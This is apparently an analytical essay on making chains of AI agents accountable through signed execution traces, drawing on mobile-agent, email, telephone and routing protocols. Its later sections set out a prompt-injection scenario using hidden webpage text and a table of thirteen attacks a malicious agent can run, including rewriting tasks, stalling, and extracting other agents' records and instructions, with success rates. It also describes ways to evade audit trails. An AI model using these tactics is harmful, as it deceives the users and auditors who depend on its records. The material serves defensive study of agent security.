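In the 1990s, researchers faced the same problem with *mobile agents*, programs that moved between computers and ran on each one. Such a program might visit several airlines' computers to collect ticket offers, choosing each stop based on what it had learned so far. Any of these computers, called hosts, could delete a rival's cheaper offer before sending the program on. A host corresponds to an intermediary in a chain of AI agents, and its offer to a record.

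*Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) proposed protocols that let a program's owner detect, when the program returned, whether a host had altered what it carried. *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, 2003) describes how, in schemes of this kind, each host linked its offer to the others by signing it together with a hash of the earlier data and the identity of the next host. Hash links and naming the next host were therefore in use long before Ads.chain.

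Karjoth and colleagues claimed that their protocols resisted truncation. But according to Claessens and colleagues, the definition of truncation resistance behind that claim made an exception for a host that colludes with the attacker.

Three years later, Roth (2001), in *On the Robustness of Some Cryptographic Protocols for Mobile Agent Protection*, found flaws in these protocols and in those of two other groups, including some that relied on secure hardware. One type of flaw allowed an *interleaving attack*, in which the attacker gets an honest host to sign a genuine offer for the attacker's own program, then passes it off as an offer to the victim's program. The owner of that program sees a valid signature from a host that never dealt with the program.

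The signature was weak because it wasn't tied to one journey of one program. A later scheme had the owner sign a hash of the program's code along with an identifier unique to each journey, so every host could check which journey the offers belonged to. In the laptop purchase, the task identifier and U's signed request serve this purpose. Roth (2002) also published replacement protocols intended to resist interleaving.

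Collusion was harder to stop. *Defenses against the Truncation of Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents* (Cheng and Wei, 2002) describes how two hosts on the route can discard every offer the program collected from the hosts between them. The earlier host makes a new offer that names the later one as the next stop, just as A signed a second record naming C.

A single host can do the same if the program visits it twice. This matters for AI agents because one agent often handles several steps of a task. Suppose B and C finish their work and return the task to A. A could discard their records and send U a new record 1 with the final result, as if it had done everything itself. A needs no accomplice, so this attack is possible even if dishonest agents don't collude. An auditor who asked B or C for their copies would detect it.

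Cheng and Wei proposed a different kind of co-signature as a remedy. Each host had to get its own offer signed by the previous host before the program moved on. The signed text included a hash that committed the host to the program's next stop, and the previous host would sign only once per visit.

Applied to the laptop purchase, this would stop A and C. U would sign A's record with B named as A's successor. To switch to C, A would need another signature from U, and U's software would refuse. Liu and Yu's co-signatures don't prevent the switch, because the text the parent signs doesn't fix who comes after the child. Further along the path, two dishonest agents would need help from whoever came before the earlier one to make such a switch. The drawback is that every party has to stay online until the next one has chosen its successor, and has to remember what it has signed.

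*Analysis of a Free Roaming Agent Result-Truncation Defense Scheme* (Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, 2004) describes a flaw in this scheme as well. To keep the hosts' identities private, Cheng and Wei had them sign with temporary keys, and each host created the key for the next one. If the program went from one host to a neighbour and straight back, the first host already had the neighbour's key. It could give itself the co-signature it needed, then work with any later host to cut out the offers between them.

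Zhou and colleagues suggested either forbidding such a return or letting each host create its own temporary key. They developed the second idea into a protocol in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (2004), which calls truncation one of the hardest problems for such programs. Each host's temporary public key appears inside an encrypted part that the host has signed and only the owner can read, so the owner would notice a substituted key. Zhou and colleagues argue that the protocol withstands any two colluding hosts and could be extended to withstand larger groups. They support this with a brief informal analysis, not a proof, which also shows that three hosts in the right positions could still cut the chain.

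Cheng and Wei offered a second protocol that isn't designed to prevent truncation. If two hosts replace the offers they removed with false ones, it detects the replacement and identifies both hosts, so the owner can prosecute them. It relies mainly on the hosts proving their identities to each other. Under the equivocation theorem, U would have a case against A alone, and C's deployer could keep its commission.

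## What happens when a hop leaves no record?

C's deployer can hide something from U without forging anything, by leaving a step unrecorded, holding back a record or letting the task end unfinished. Honest firms also leave gaps when their software doesn't support the protocol or their server is down. A verifier sees something different in each case.

| What happened | What the verifier sees | What the verifier can infer |
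| --- | --- | --- |
| B doesn't use the protocol | A's record names B, but the next record is C's | B's record is missing, and other agents may have handled the task too |
| C takes an action and doesn't record it | A chain that passes every check | Nothing |
| Somebody withholds the last records | A valid chain whose last record is addressed to an agent instead of U | The task is unfinished or later records exist, and the agent named last is the one to ask |
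| An agent drops the task | No result by the deadline | One of two agents is at fault, if certain assumptions hold |

### Companies that don't sign

In the ad sale, if sellside.example doesn't use Ads.chain, it ignores the extra fields and forwards the newspaper's request to exchange.example, which does sign. The newspaper's record names sellside.example as its successor, but the next signature is from exchange.example. The buyer's platform can tell that sellside.example's record is missing, but not whether sellside.example chose this exchange or the request went through other resellers first.

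Pastor and colleagues accept such gaps so that companies can adopt the protocol one at a time. But this weakens the rule of naming a successor, which is supposed to stop an exchange from selling a copied request. If an exchange copies the newspaper's signed record and adds its own, the result looks the same as a sale through a platform that doesn't sign, so a buyer who accepts such sales will also accept the copy. The buyer could check whether sellside.example has published a signing certificate, which would make its missing record suspicious, but the exchange could still plausibly claim that the request came through a company without a certificate.

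Pastor and colleagues conjecture, without data, that some buyers would pay less for ad space with a gap in its chain and others would refuse it, pushing the remaining companies to join. This seems plausible once complete chains are common. But early on, almost every chain would have a gap, so a buyer who refused ad space with gaps would have little left to buy. A seller still couldn't hide a gap by declaring the chain complete, as it can with the unsigned SupplyChain flag, because it would need the missing company's key.

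The Verified Execution Trace excludes agents that don't sign, which can make a missing record harder to notice. If B wants help from X, a specialist agent that doesn't sign, B can send X a question outside the protocol and sign the answer as its own completed work. U's list of allowed agents doesn't prevent this because it restricts only who can sign a record. Under Ads.chain's looser rule, B would have less reason to hide X.

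### Actions that nobody wrote down

Numbering the records can expose later deletions, but it may not fully solve this problem. Say C's deployer keeps a log of C's calls to outside services. At noon the log has three entries, and the deployer sends U a signed statement of that count. If the deployer deletes an entry that evening, the log will have only two, and U can use the statement to prove that one is missing.

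Suppose C makes four calls but logs only three, like the agent whose log omitted one of four emails. The deployer's count will still match the log, because the count includes only records and the fourth call never had one. Deleting an entry at 11:59, before anyone outside has the count, has the same effect.

The step numbers in a trace have the same limit. If they run 0, 1, 2, 3, no numbered record between 0 and 3 is missing, but B's exchange with X never had a number. To find that exchange, an auditor would need evidence from someone other than B, such as X's copy of the question. In C's case, the evidence could be a receipt from the shop.

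### A chain that stops early

The last records are the easiest to withhold because the fewest parties have them. In the laptop purchase, all three agents have record 1, but only C and U have record 3, in which C reports the order.

U might be the one withholding records. For example, C's report may have warned that the shop doesn't take returns, and U now wants its insurer to pay for 90 unwanted laptops. U could give the insurer only records 0 to 2. Those records would verify, but a finished trace has to end with a record addressed to the user, and record 2 is addressed to C. The insurer would therefore know to ask C's deployer for the missing records. Laws and colleagues don't consider this case because they assume that users are honest, but their completion check would still detect that the trace is incomplete.

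That check works only if the format marks the end of a task. If any record could be the last one, records 0 to 2 would look like a complete but shorter task. Even with an end marker, a shortened trace looks the same as a task in progress until the deadline passes.

### Who dropped the task?

U set a deadline of 12:00 and has received nothing by then. The auditor asks A, B and C for the longest trace each has seen. The longest one that verifies ends with record 2, in which B hands the purchase to C. Laws and colleagues prove that in this situation at least one of B and C is malicious.

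They start by supposing that B and C are both honest. B would then have delegated only if C had enough time left, and C would have received the message and sent one of its own before the deadline. If C's message passed the task to another agent, C would have a longer trace to give the auditor. If it contained a result, U would have received it in time. Neither happened, so at least one of B and C isn't honest.

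The auditor can't tell whether B signed record 2 and never sent it, or C received it and did nothing. A denial from C doesn't change the evidence. A signed acknowledgment from C would prove that C received the record, but the protocol doesn't include one, and a dishonest C could withhold it.

A dishonest B remains a suspect but can choose whether A or C is suspected with it. If B shows the auditor record 2, the suspects are B and C. If B withholds record 2 and denies that A sent it anything, the longest trace ends with A's record, and the suspects are A and B. For pairs of suspects in general, Laws and colleagues expect a reputation scheme to identify the culprit over time, because the culprit keeps appearing in failed handovers while its honest neighbours work without trouble elsewhere. This is reasonable for agents that work together often, but it doesn't help U with one lost order.

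The theorem also assumes reliable delivery, meaning that every message between honest agents arrives unaltered and within a known delay. If the network loses B's message, both agents could be honest, and the theorem's conclusion would then be false. For ordinary business software, a safer reading than "malicious" would be that at least one of the two agents failed, or the connection between them did.

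The assumption about timeouts is more demanding. An honest agent must send its next message before the deadline, whether or not it has finished, and may delegate only if the receiver can do the same. But B doesn't know how busy C is. Tasks in the experiments took more than four times as long on average with one model as with the other, so B would need to allow plenty of extra time. An honest C would also break the rule if it crashed.

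A dishonest agent can also waste the time without dropping the task. Laws and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker kept sending the task to an honest agent with instructions to send it back. With one model, this led to about 12 times as many handovers as normal, and the task took 2.4 times as long. If an honest agent then returns an unfinished answer just before noon, the task hasn't missed its deadline, so the theorem doesn't apply.

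Finally, the auditor must be able to collect the traces. Suppose U's list includes another agent, D, and C passed the purchase to D, which dropped it. C's deployer could prove this with record 3, but it has gone out of business, or its lawyers won't release a file that contains other firms' prices. D provides no trace either. The longest available trace is now B's, so the auditor suspects B and C, neither of which dropped the task, and has no reason to look at D. Under the theorem's definition, C isn't honest if it doesn't hand over its trace, even if the reason is that its deployer went bankrupt.

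The proof doesn't need the protocol's assumption that dishonest agents don't collude, because it considers only the last two agents in the trace. But if C and D collude, C can still protect D by withholding record 3, which puts suspicion on B and C instead. None of the attacks in the experiments dropped a task, so no test shows how well the method works in practice.

### Email servers that didn't take part

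Email has long had the same problem with intermediaries. A receiving server uses the sending server's network address and a DKIM signature to check whether a message comes from the domain in its "From" line. Mailing lists send messages from their own servers and often add a footer, so legitimate mail can fail both checks.

Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, proposed a chain of records as a remedy. Each participating server adds a numbered set of three items to the message:

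- the results of its checks when the message arrived;
- a signature on the message as it left;
- a seal, which is a signature on all the sets so far.

A subscriber's mail server can then see that, according to the mailing list's server, the message passed the checks before the list changed it.

A server that doesn't use ARC doesn't add a numbered set to the message. If it forwards the message unchanged, the servers before and after it add sets 1 and 2, and the chain passes as if the server didn't exist. ARC sets don't name the next server, so the receiver has no mismatch to detect. If the server adds a footer, the signature in set 1 fails at the next server that uses ARC, and nobody can repair or continue the chain. A message may also arrive with no sets, either because it came straight from the author's server or because the earlier servers don't use ARC.

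Under the specification, receivers must treat a message with a broken chain like one without a chain. Pastor and colleagues had hoped for a penalty instead. Andersen and colleagues expected many servers to go on changing messages without signing them, so a penalty would have affected a lot of legitimate mail.

In an April 2026 draft, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine proposed retiring ARC. They report that it was useful inside single organisations, which already trusted their own servers. Outside them, a receiver also had to decide which signers to trust. Even early adopters never built a robust reputation system for this and relied on fixed lists of trusted forwarders, which didn't scale to the whole internet. Adams and Levine also point out that a valid chain gives no information about handlers that didn't sign, or about what the signers changed.

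It is hard to say how widely companies use ARC, as the draft gives no figures. Seth Blank (2026), who co-chairs the responsible IETF group but was writing as an individual, replied to an earlier version of the proposal that Google and Microsoft had strongly adopted ARC and found it valuable. Blank gave no figures either, and asked the large providers to share theirs. ARC was still an experimental standard in late November, according to *ARC is being retired* (2026), an article by Suped, which sells email monitoring. The group's other chair had proposed dropping the draft and returning to the question once ARC's successor is finished.

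That successor is also still a draft. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) has each signer record the address it is sending the message to, or name the domain that must sign next. If a server forwards the message to a different address without signing, the new address won't match the last signature, and the receiver will notice. A server that passes the message along without changing its content or delivery addresses still doesn't need to sign. Signers that alter a message must describe their changes, normally in enough detail for a receiver to undo them.

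DKIM2 is also stricter about broken chains. A server must not forward a message that fails the full check unless it has a prior arrangement with the receiver, but it can delete the earlier records and start a new chain at number 1. The signer of the new chain needs a key that matches the domain in the "From" line, so a mailing list that restarted the chain would usually have to put its own address there. The reader would see that the list had taken responsibility for the message, but the message would no longer carry a record of its earlier path.

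The draft even allows records of hops that never took place. A company that receives mail under one domain and forwards it under another can sign an extra record of an imaginary transfer between the two to keep the chain connected. This is harmless if one company runs both domains, but an auditor who counted signatures would overcount the hops.

### Phone calls and internet routes

STIR/SHAKEN, a system for phone calls, uses one signature instead of a chain. The phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number, the number called and the time, and adds a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The top grade means the company vouches that the customer may use the number, while the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. The companies in between pass the signature on, and the last one checks it.

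Older telephone equipment has no place for the signature, so a single old link on the route removes it. The last company receives an unsigned call and can't tell whether anybody signed it. A company after the old link can add a new signature, but usually only at the lowest grade. US rules have required large phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks since 2021, but a call that crosses an older network still loses its signature. To trace such a call, investigators have to ask each company in turn where the call came from, much as the auditor has to ask each agent for its trace.

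Internet routing has the design closest to a chain of agents. Tens of thousands of networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. Under BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017 as RFC 8205, each network signs the path so far together with the name of the network it is sending the announcement to, so every record links to the one before it and names its successor.

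When a network that supports BGPsec sends a route to a neighbour that doesn't, it must remove all the signatures and send an ordinary, unsigned path. Neither the neighbour nor any network after it can restore the signatures. One hop that doesn't take part therefore destroys the evidence about every hop before it, whereas in Ads.chain the records from before the missing hop remain.

Almost no networks use BGPsec. Until most do, a network has to accept unsigned routes to reach the rest of the internet, so an attacker can announce a false route without signatures. The first networks to sign get little protection, so others have little reason to follow. Many more networks have adopted a simpler system of signed statements about who may announce which addresses. The advertising industry made a similar choice when it adopted ads.txt but not the experimental Ads.chain.

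### How agents differ

Email and routing networks carried huge amounts of unsigned traffic before anyone proposed signatures, so receivers couldn't practically reject it. But a company that sets up a new system of agents can require signatures from the first day, and a user with a list of three allowed agents loses little by refusing everyone else. Partial adoption may therefore be less of an obstacle for agents than it was for email or routing, at least in small groups of firms that know one another. In an open market where agents find their own helpers, U would be in much the same position as a mail server receiving a message from an unknown sender.

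In other ways, missing records are a harder problem with agents than with email. A mail server that forwards a message unchanged can stay out of the chain without doing harm. An agent is on the path because it changes the work, so a missing record may hide the step where 10 became 100. DKIM2 lets a receiver remove an added footer and recover the original message, but nobody can reconstruct A's sentence from B's order.

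The three networks also carry the message, call or route itself along the path they record, so the receiver can examine it even if half the signatures are missing. But C sends the order to the shop rather than to U, so U may have only C's report to examine until the laptops arrive.

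## Can each record be tied to one responsible party?

Suppose every agent in the laptop purchase signs its records, nobody withholds anything, and the trace passes every check. U now wants its money back from the company responsible for the faulty step. The trace gives U a public key and a name, but U still has to find out who they belong to.

### Names that anyone can register

A key tied to an internet domain, as in Ads.chain and ads.cert, identifies only whoever controls the domain, and anyone can buy a domain. IAB Tech Lab deliberately did not create a central authority over business identity for ads.cert, but it suggested that accreditation bodies list the call signs of companies they had vetted.

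*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) identifies each agent by the SHA-256 hash of its public key. Nobody can take over another agent's identifier without that agent's private key, but anyone can create many identifiers by generating new keys. The design therefore also requires a certificate that names the identifier.

If enrolment is open, C's deployer can invent a hop. It registers a second agent, D, under a new domain. C passes the purchase to D, and D buys the overpriced laptops. C's record names D as the successor, both keys sign the hop, and every hash matches. The trace is accurate, since C did hand the task to D. When U complains, C's deployer blames D, whose domain leads to a company that has never existed. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one operator poses as several parties.

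*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied registrations under ERC-8004, a proposed standard that lets anyone register agents on public blockchains. By 13 May 2026 there were 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of those on each chain had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is harmless. For example, one platform's account registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

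Ratings from other users cannot replace vetting. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of the reviewers on the three blockchains as coordinated fakes. The median manipulation cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

Counting keys is also a poor way to count people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Running 88 agents isn't fraud, but an auditor who treated each one as an independent witness would be badly misled.

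### Restricting who can enrol

In Liu and Yu's design, each verifier keeps its own list of approved deployers and their keys, much as a browser keeps a list of certificate authorities. D isn't on the list, so the verifier rejects D's record.

In the Verified Execution Trace, U signs a list of allowed agents, which serves the same purpose for a single task. The list helps only if U knows who owns the agents on it. If one company runs both B and C under different names, the list lets both in. Restricting enrolment also shuts out honest newcomers, such as a small firm that offers a better price but hasn't been vetted yet.

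*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a legal entity with a verified identity. Someone could still use a shell company, but setting one up takes money and paperwork, whereas creating a new key is free.

Whoever checks users' identities must do so honestly. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) considers what a malicious operator of a central registry could do. The operator could enrol users without checking that they are real people, and their agents' signatures would then not lead to a real person. The registry also stores email addresses and login details, which a thief could use against honest users. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists as an open problem how to stop one operator from posing as many agents when there is no single registrar to rely on. Biometric checks can show that a human is enrolling only once, but they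 don't work for agents, which an operator can easily copy.

*AgentValve* (2026) keeps the registry open and limits the money at risk instead. Honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others. An attacker's fake identities can't raise the total trust that honest agents extend to the group by vouching for one another. This caps U's loss without identifying who caused it, which may be good enough for small purchases.

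A registry can also change after the event. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a registry for companies that run AI models. Each company publishes a hash of its list of keys under its own domain, so that a thief with the registrar's key can't add false keys in its name. But a company can also report one of its own keys as compromised, which invalidates everything it ever signed with that key. Flores acknowledges that an outsider can't tell a genuine compromise from a false report. This weakens non-repudiation considerably, because C's deployer could disown the order for 100 laptops by claiming its key was stolen. Flores recommends that verifiers save their verdict with the version of the registry they used, and U should do this as soon as the trace arrives.

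### Who holds the key?

A private key is least safe in the text that the model reads, because another agent may persuade the model to repeat it. In tests by Laws and colleagues, a malicious agent asked others for their stored records of past tasks. It recovered 94% of the relevant records with one model and 55% with another, measured by overlap in wording. Requests for an agent's confidential instructions recovered 1% and 33%. A key kept in those instructions would be at similar risk.

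The program around the model can hold the key instead, as in *Agent Trust Infrastructure*. This keeps the key away from the model, but an attacker who takes over the program can sign anything. Liu and Yu put the key in software that the deployer runs separately from the agent. The agent neither holds the key nor fills in the fields of the signed record.

A hosting company can also manage the credentials. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, the platform gives each agent an automatically renewed certificate that lasts 24 hours. The agent's identifier contains the customer's organisation number and the path of the resource that hosts the agent. These certificates are for logging in to other services, not for signing records of work. But a signing scheme that worked the same way would have one advantage for U, because a company with no stake in the laptops would vouch for who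 ran C.

Many organisations don't give agents separate identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by Aembit, which sells identity management for agents. In 43% of organisations, agents used shared service accounts, which are logins for software, and in 31% they could act under a human user's identity. Even with better tools, copies of an agent may share an identity. *Agent Identity and Access Management* explains that on Kubernetes, a common system for running many copies of a program, every copy under one service account gets the same identity.

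If copies of C within one company share a key, it matters little to U, because every copy can be traced to the same deployer. The deployer has more reason to care, since it needs to find the faulty copy and stop it. Having agents sign with human identities is worse for everyone, because the record would show that an employee ordered the laptops when an agent did.

Short-lived agents cause a different problem, because a replacement may not keep the old agent's identifier. If a Google Cloud customer deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new identifier. C's deployer could do this after the disputed purchase, and the new C would have a clean history. An auditor would need a dated list of past identifiers and their owners. In ERC-8004, each identity is a token that its holder can transfer, so the owner can change while the identity stays the same. A fraudster could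 buy an honest agent's identity along with its ratings.

### What exactly did the agent release?

Liu and Yu call their method *output attestation*. Applied to C's order for 100 laptops, it works as follows:

1. C's model writes the order.
2. The deployer's signing software, the *runtime*, computes the SHA-256 hash of the exact bytes before they leave.
3. The runtime puts the hash in a record with the deployer's name, the times of creation and expiry, a random number and a reference to B's record, and signs all of it.
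4. The shop hashes the bytes it received and compares the result with the record. It also checks that its own list of approved deployers includes the key and doesn't mark it as revoked, that the record hasn't expired and that the signature is valid.

If someone on the network changed an order from 10 to 100, the hashes would differ. If every check passes on an order for 100, the shop knows that the deployer's runtime released that order, whatever led the model to write it.

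All of this assumes an honest runtime. A compromised one can replace the 10 that C wrote with 100 and sign the result, and the shop would see a valid record. The signature still ties the order to C's deployer, but it no longer shows what the agent produced. A deployer investigating its own agent can reasonably assume that the runtime is honest. But in a dispute between U and C's deployer, U would have to trust software that the deployer controls.

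The prototype also signs each output separately, without session or sequence numbers. If C sent "order 100" and then "make that 10", a verifier couldn't confirm that it had both messages in the right order.

Hardware can provide some evidence about the runtime. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an outsider can check one through *remote attestation*. The processor hashes the code and settings it loads. It then signs the hash and a random number from the outsider, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The outsider checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a program it trusts, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.

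*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that this is useful in addition to an identity because an agent can present valid credentials while running a tampered model. If the signing key exists only inside the protected area, U can also learn which program made the signatures. But the hash describes the software at launch. It doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes or that no web page misled the model later.

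An attacker with physical access can also defeat the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. An attacker with an attestation key can run AI workloads without the protection and still pass the checks. A deployer that owns its servers has the physical access required for this attack, so attestation is more convincing when C's deployer rents machines from a cloud company that has no part in the dispute.

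### A signature from the model's provider

C's deployer might say that the 100 came from the model, which another company runs. U can't check this, because the model's response passed through the deployer's own software. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a harness inserted a sentence that the model had never produced, and the harness's hash chain still verified. A signature by the model's provider on the original response would have exposed the insertion.

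*Beyond Training* (2026) says that Anthropic already signs its models' reasoning and that Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let a provider recognise its own text when a customer sends it back. Outsiders can't verify them, so they are no more useful to an auditor than the codes in ads.cert.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that outsiders can check. The provider signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the response. If the response arrives in pieces, each piece extends a hash chain that starts from the request, so nobody can drop, reorder or add a piece unnoticed. An intermediary company that rewrites either one can sign a receipt linking the old version to the new one. Guan cites an audit of unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints failed a test of which model was answering.

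Flores's proposal adds a random number that the customer chooses, so nobody can pass off an old response as the answer to a new request. The provider also publishes whether it signs every response. If it says it signs them all, a missing signature is suspicious.

Both proposals leave U dependent on the provider's honesty. Flores points out that a provider can name one model, run a cheaper one, and still produce a valid signature. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to close this gap with a mathematical proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The provider first commits to its model's weights and any hidden instructions without revealing them. It then proves that the response came from a computation consistent with them, apart from deviations below a public threshold. Such a proof could show that the named model wrote "100", but not why it did.

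### Two neighbours, two stories

Suppose C rejects the purchase and reports that B's signature was invalid. B's deployer says the signature was valid when B sent it and shows the auditor a valid copy, but the deployer could have made that copy after the complaint. C's deployer shows an invalid copy, but anyone can invalidate a signature by changing one character. Unless a trusted third party observed the exchange, the auditor can't tell whether B sent an invalid signature or C falsely reported one.

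Laws and colleagues therefore put both agents in the *blame set*, the list of parties that could be responsible for a violation. Their proof, like the one for dropped tasks, starts by assuming that both agents are honest. An honest B signs correctly, includes the right hash and, under full-trace verification, extends only a trace that it has checked. The proof again assumes reliable delivery, so the message arrives unaltered. C's checks must then succeed, and an honest C wouldn't reject the message. But C did reject it, so at least one of the two is malicious.

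The proof also works only if both companies' software turns a record into bytes in exactly the same way. If B's software sorts the fields alphabetically and C's doesn't, they compute different hashes, and a valid signature fails verification even though both agents are honest. Liu and Yu acknowledge that their own prototype doesn't fully implement the standard format meant to prevent this.

Some violations have only one suspect. If B signs a record with a later deadline than the one U set, B's signature is evidence that B is responsible. But for four of the thirteen kinds of attack in the experiments by Laws and colleagues, full-trace verification caught the attack at a link between two agents. The blame set always contained both the attacker and one innocent agent.

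Network engineers have long worked with the same limit. *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet* (Barak, Goldberg and Xiao, 2009) presents protocols that trace lost or altered data to a link on a path, even when machines on the path are hostile. *Authenticated Adversarial Routing* (2008) presents a protocol that identifies a single corrupt machine. Neighbouring machines sign all their exchanges, and the sender can almost always find a culprit if every machine sends a complete report. One missing report can be enough to prevent this, so a corrupt machine has a strong incentive to withhold its own.

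Laws and colleagues suggest a reputation scheme for pairs of suspects, which would narrow the blame over several incidents. If the pairs are {A, B}, {B, C} and {B, E}, where E is another agent, B is the only agent in all three.

Repeated incidents narrow the blame only if the registry already keeps fake identities out, so that each name belongs to a different operator. With open enrolment, C's deployer can frame an honest rival, B. It registers C1, C2 and C3, and each of them accepts a task from B and then complains about the signature. The blame sets are {B, C1}, {B, C2} and {B, C3}, and B looks guilty because it is the only name in all three. A dishonest B can also abandon its name after two or three incidents and start again under a new one.

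### Steps with several authors

Even with an honest registry and secure keys, a harmful step may have no single author. Suppose A splits the purchase between two agents. B1 finds the cheapest offer and reports "ten-packs at 5,900 euros". B2 works out how many laptops the new team needs and reports "10". C combines the two reports and orders ten ten-packs.

Both reports are true. C's deployer signed the order, and C should have noticed that B2 meant laptops, not packs. But A's deployer split the task so that neither B1 nor B2 could see the problem, and B1 could have mentioned the price per laptop. In the graph version of the trace, C's record refers to both reports, so an auditor can find every contribution to the mistake, but the graph can't show how much each one mattered.

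Several parties can also shape a hop that only one of them signs. Suppose U asks for "laptops for the new team, as cheaply as possible". C's deployer has instructed C to always take bulk discounts, and the shop's price tool returns text recommending orders of 100. The model, which another company runs, turns all this into an order for 100 laptops, and the deployer's key signs it.

Ads.chain's rule of single custody clearly identifies the responsible party for ads because only one company at a time can hold the right to resell a space. Here, that party would be C's deployer, which held the task. But the wording of an order can come from four parties at once, and the rule leaves out the other three. The deployer might also deny responsibility. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists owners who deny responsibility for their agents' actions among the threats an identity system has to handle.

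A fuller record would include U's signed request, a hash of the deployer's instructions, the tool's response signed by the shop, and the model's response signed by its provider. Guan's receipts could cover part of this, because they show which company rewrote a request or response on the way. They don't show that the change was reasonable, and a provider's signature doesn't rule out that the provider added hidden instructions. C's deployer is still the obvious party for U to approach first, since it chose the instructions, the tool and the model. But if the deployer wants the shop or the model's provider to share the cost, it will need evidence of what each supplied.

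## Does a valid chain show who caused the harm?

Suppose a seller hides the sentence "Business orders ship in lots of 100" in its web page, where AI agents can read it but people can't see it. B reads the page while comparing prices, treats the sentence as true and sends C a request to buy 100 laptops. B's deployer signs the record of that request honestly, because it contains exactly what B wrote.

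Every signature and hash in the trace verifies. An auditor can see that 10 became 100 at B's step, but the trace doesn't include the web page, so B looks the same as an agent that set out to cheat U. Laws and colleagues call both kinds of agent malicious, since the attacker they model may control an agent from the start or take it over during a task, for instance by prompt injection. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop the damage, but less helpful for deciding who should pay, because B's deployer is also a victim, though it may have been careless.

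An agent can also knowingly sign a false result or delegate badly, for example by giving the purchase to an agent with no experience of buying. The protocol checks whether U allowed the chosen agent, but not whether the choice was sensible.

### Thirteen attacks on a team of four

Laws and colleagues measured how much damage one malicious agent can do. They ran AgentNet with four working agents on HiddenBench, a set of tasks that split the facts among the agents so that none can find the answer alone. They trained the team on 20 tasks, then tested it on 20 new ones, five times each, with a randomly chosen agent as the attacker. Without an attacker, agents using the proprietary model gpt-6.1-sol answered 91% of the tasks correctly. Agents using Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a weaker model with public weights, answered 38% correctly.

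The attacks fall into three classes. Integrity attacks are meant to produce a wrong answer, availability attacks waste time or money, and confidentiality attacks extract private information from other agents.

| Attack | Effect measured | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Integrity* | | | |
| Return a wrong answer | Correct answers ruined | 100% | 100% |
| Get another agent to return one | Correct answers ruined | 86% | 91% |
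| Pass on a false intermediate result | Correct answers ruined | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrite the user's task | Correct answers ruined | 100% | 100% |
| Tamper with the list of completed work | Correct answers ruined | 43% | 56% |
| *Availability* | | | |
| Delegate to the least capable agent | Running time; text read | 2.7×; 3.7× | 2.3×; 1.6× |
| Keep sending the task back and forth | Running time; text read | 2.4×; 3.5× | 2.1×; 2.3× |
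| Pad the task with extra text | Running time; text read | 1.3×; 7.7× | 1.4×; 1.5× |
| Route all work through the attacker | Running time; text read | 2.7×; 5.8× | 3.2×; 4.1× |
| *Confidentiality* | | | |
| Extract one agent's stored tasks | Share recovered | 94% | 55% |
| Extract every agent's stored tasks | Share recovered | 93% | 55% |
| Identify another agent's model | Share recovered | 66% | 52% |
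| Extract another agent's instructions | Share recovered | 1% | 33% |

These figures cover only runs in which the task reached the attacker, which happened 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. The integrity figures also leave out tasks that the agents got wrong without an attacker.

A false intermediate result did much less harm with gpt-6.1-sol, whose agents still reached the right answer more than half the time. The availability attacks also lowered accuracy with that model, from 91% to between 74% and 84%. But when the attacker extracted every agent's stored tasks, accuracy stayed at 90%. A user who asks for an audit only after a bad result would probably never notice that theft.

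The four attacks that full-trace verification caught were rewriting the task, tampering with completed work, padding the task and routing all work through the attacker. All four changed text that somebody had already signed. The other nine passed every cryptographic check.

### An AI model as auditor

For those nine, Laws and colleagues gave the verified trace to an AI auditor, also running gpt-6.1-sol. Software first removes the signatures and hashes, then lists for each step the task the agent received, the part it kept, its result and the work it passed on. It also adds the number of hops and the total time, which help reveal delaying attacks. From this, the model names one agent and gives a reason in about three seconds.

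Laws and colleagues score the audit by its blame set, or list of suspects. *Recall* is the share of cases in which this list includes the attacker. For *precision*, a list that includes the attacker scores one divided by its length, so a correct list of two agents scores 50%. Averaged over all thirteen attacks, recall was 98% and precision 83%.

The gap comes from the four attacks that full-trace verification caught. For these, the list always included the agents at both ends of a link, so recall was 100% and precision 50%. The AI auditor always names a single agent, so its recall and precision are equal, averaging about 97% across its nine attacks. Overall precision is therefore (9 × 97 + 4 × 50) / 13, or about 83%.

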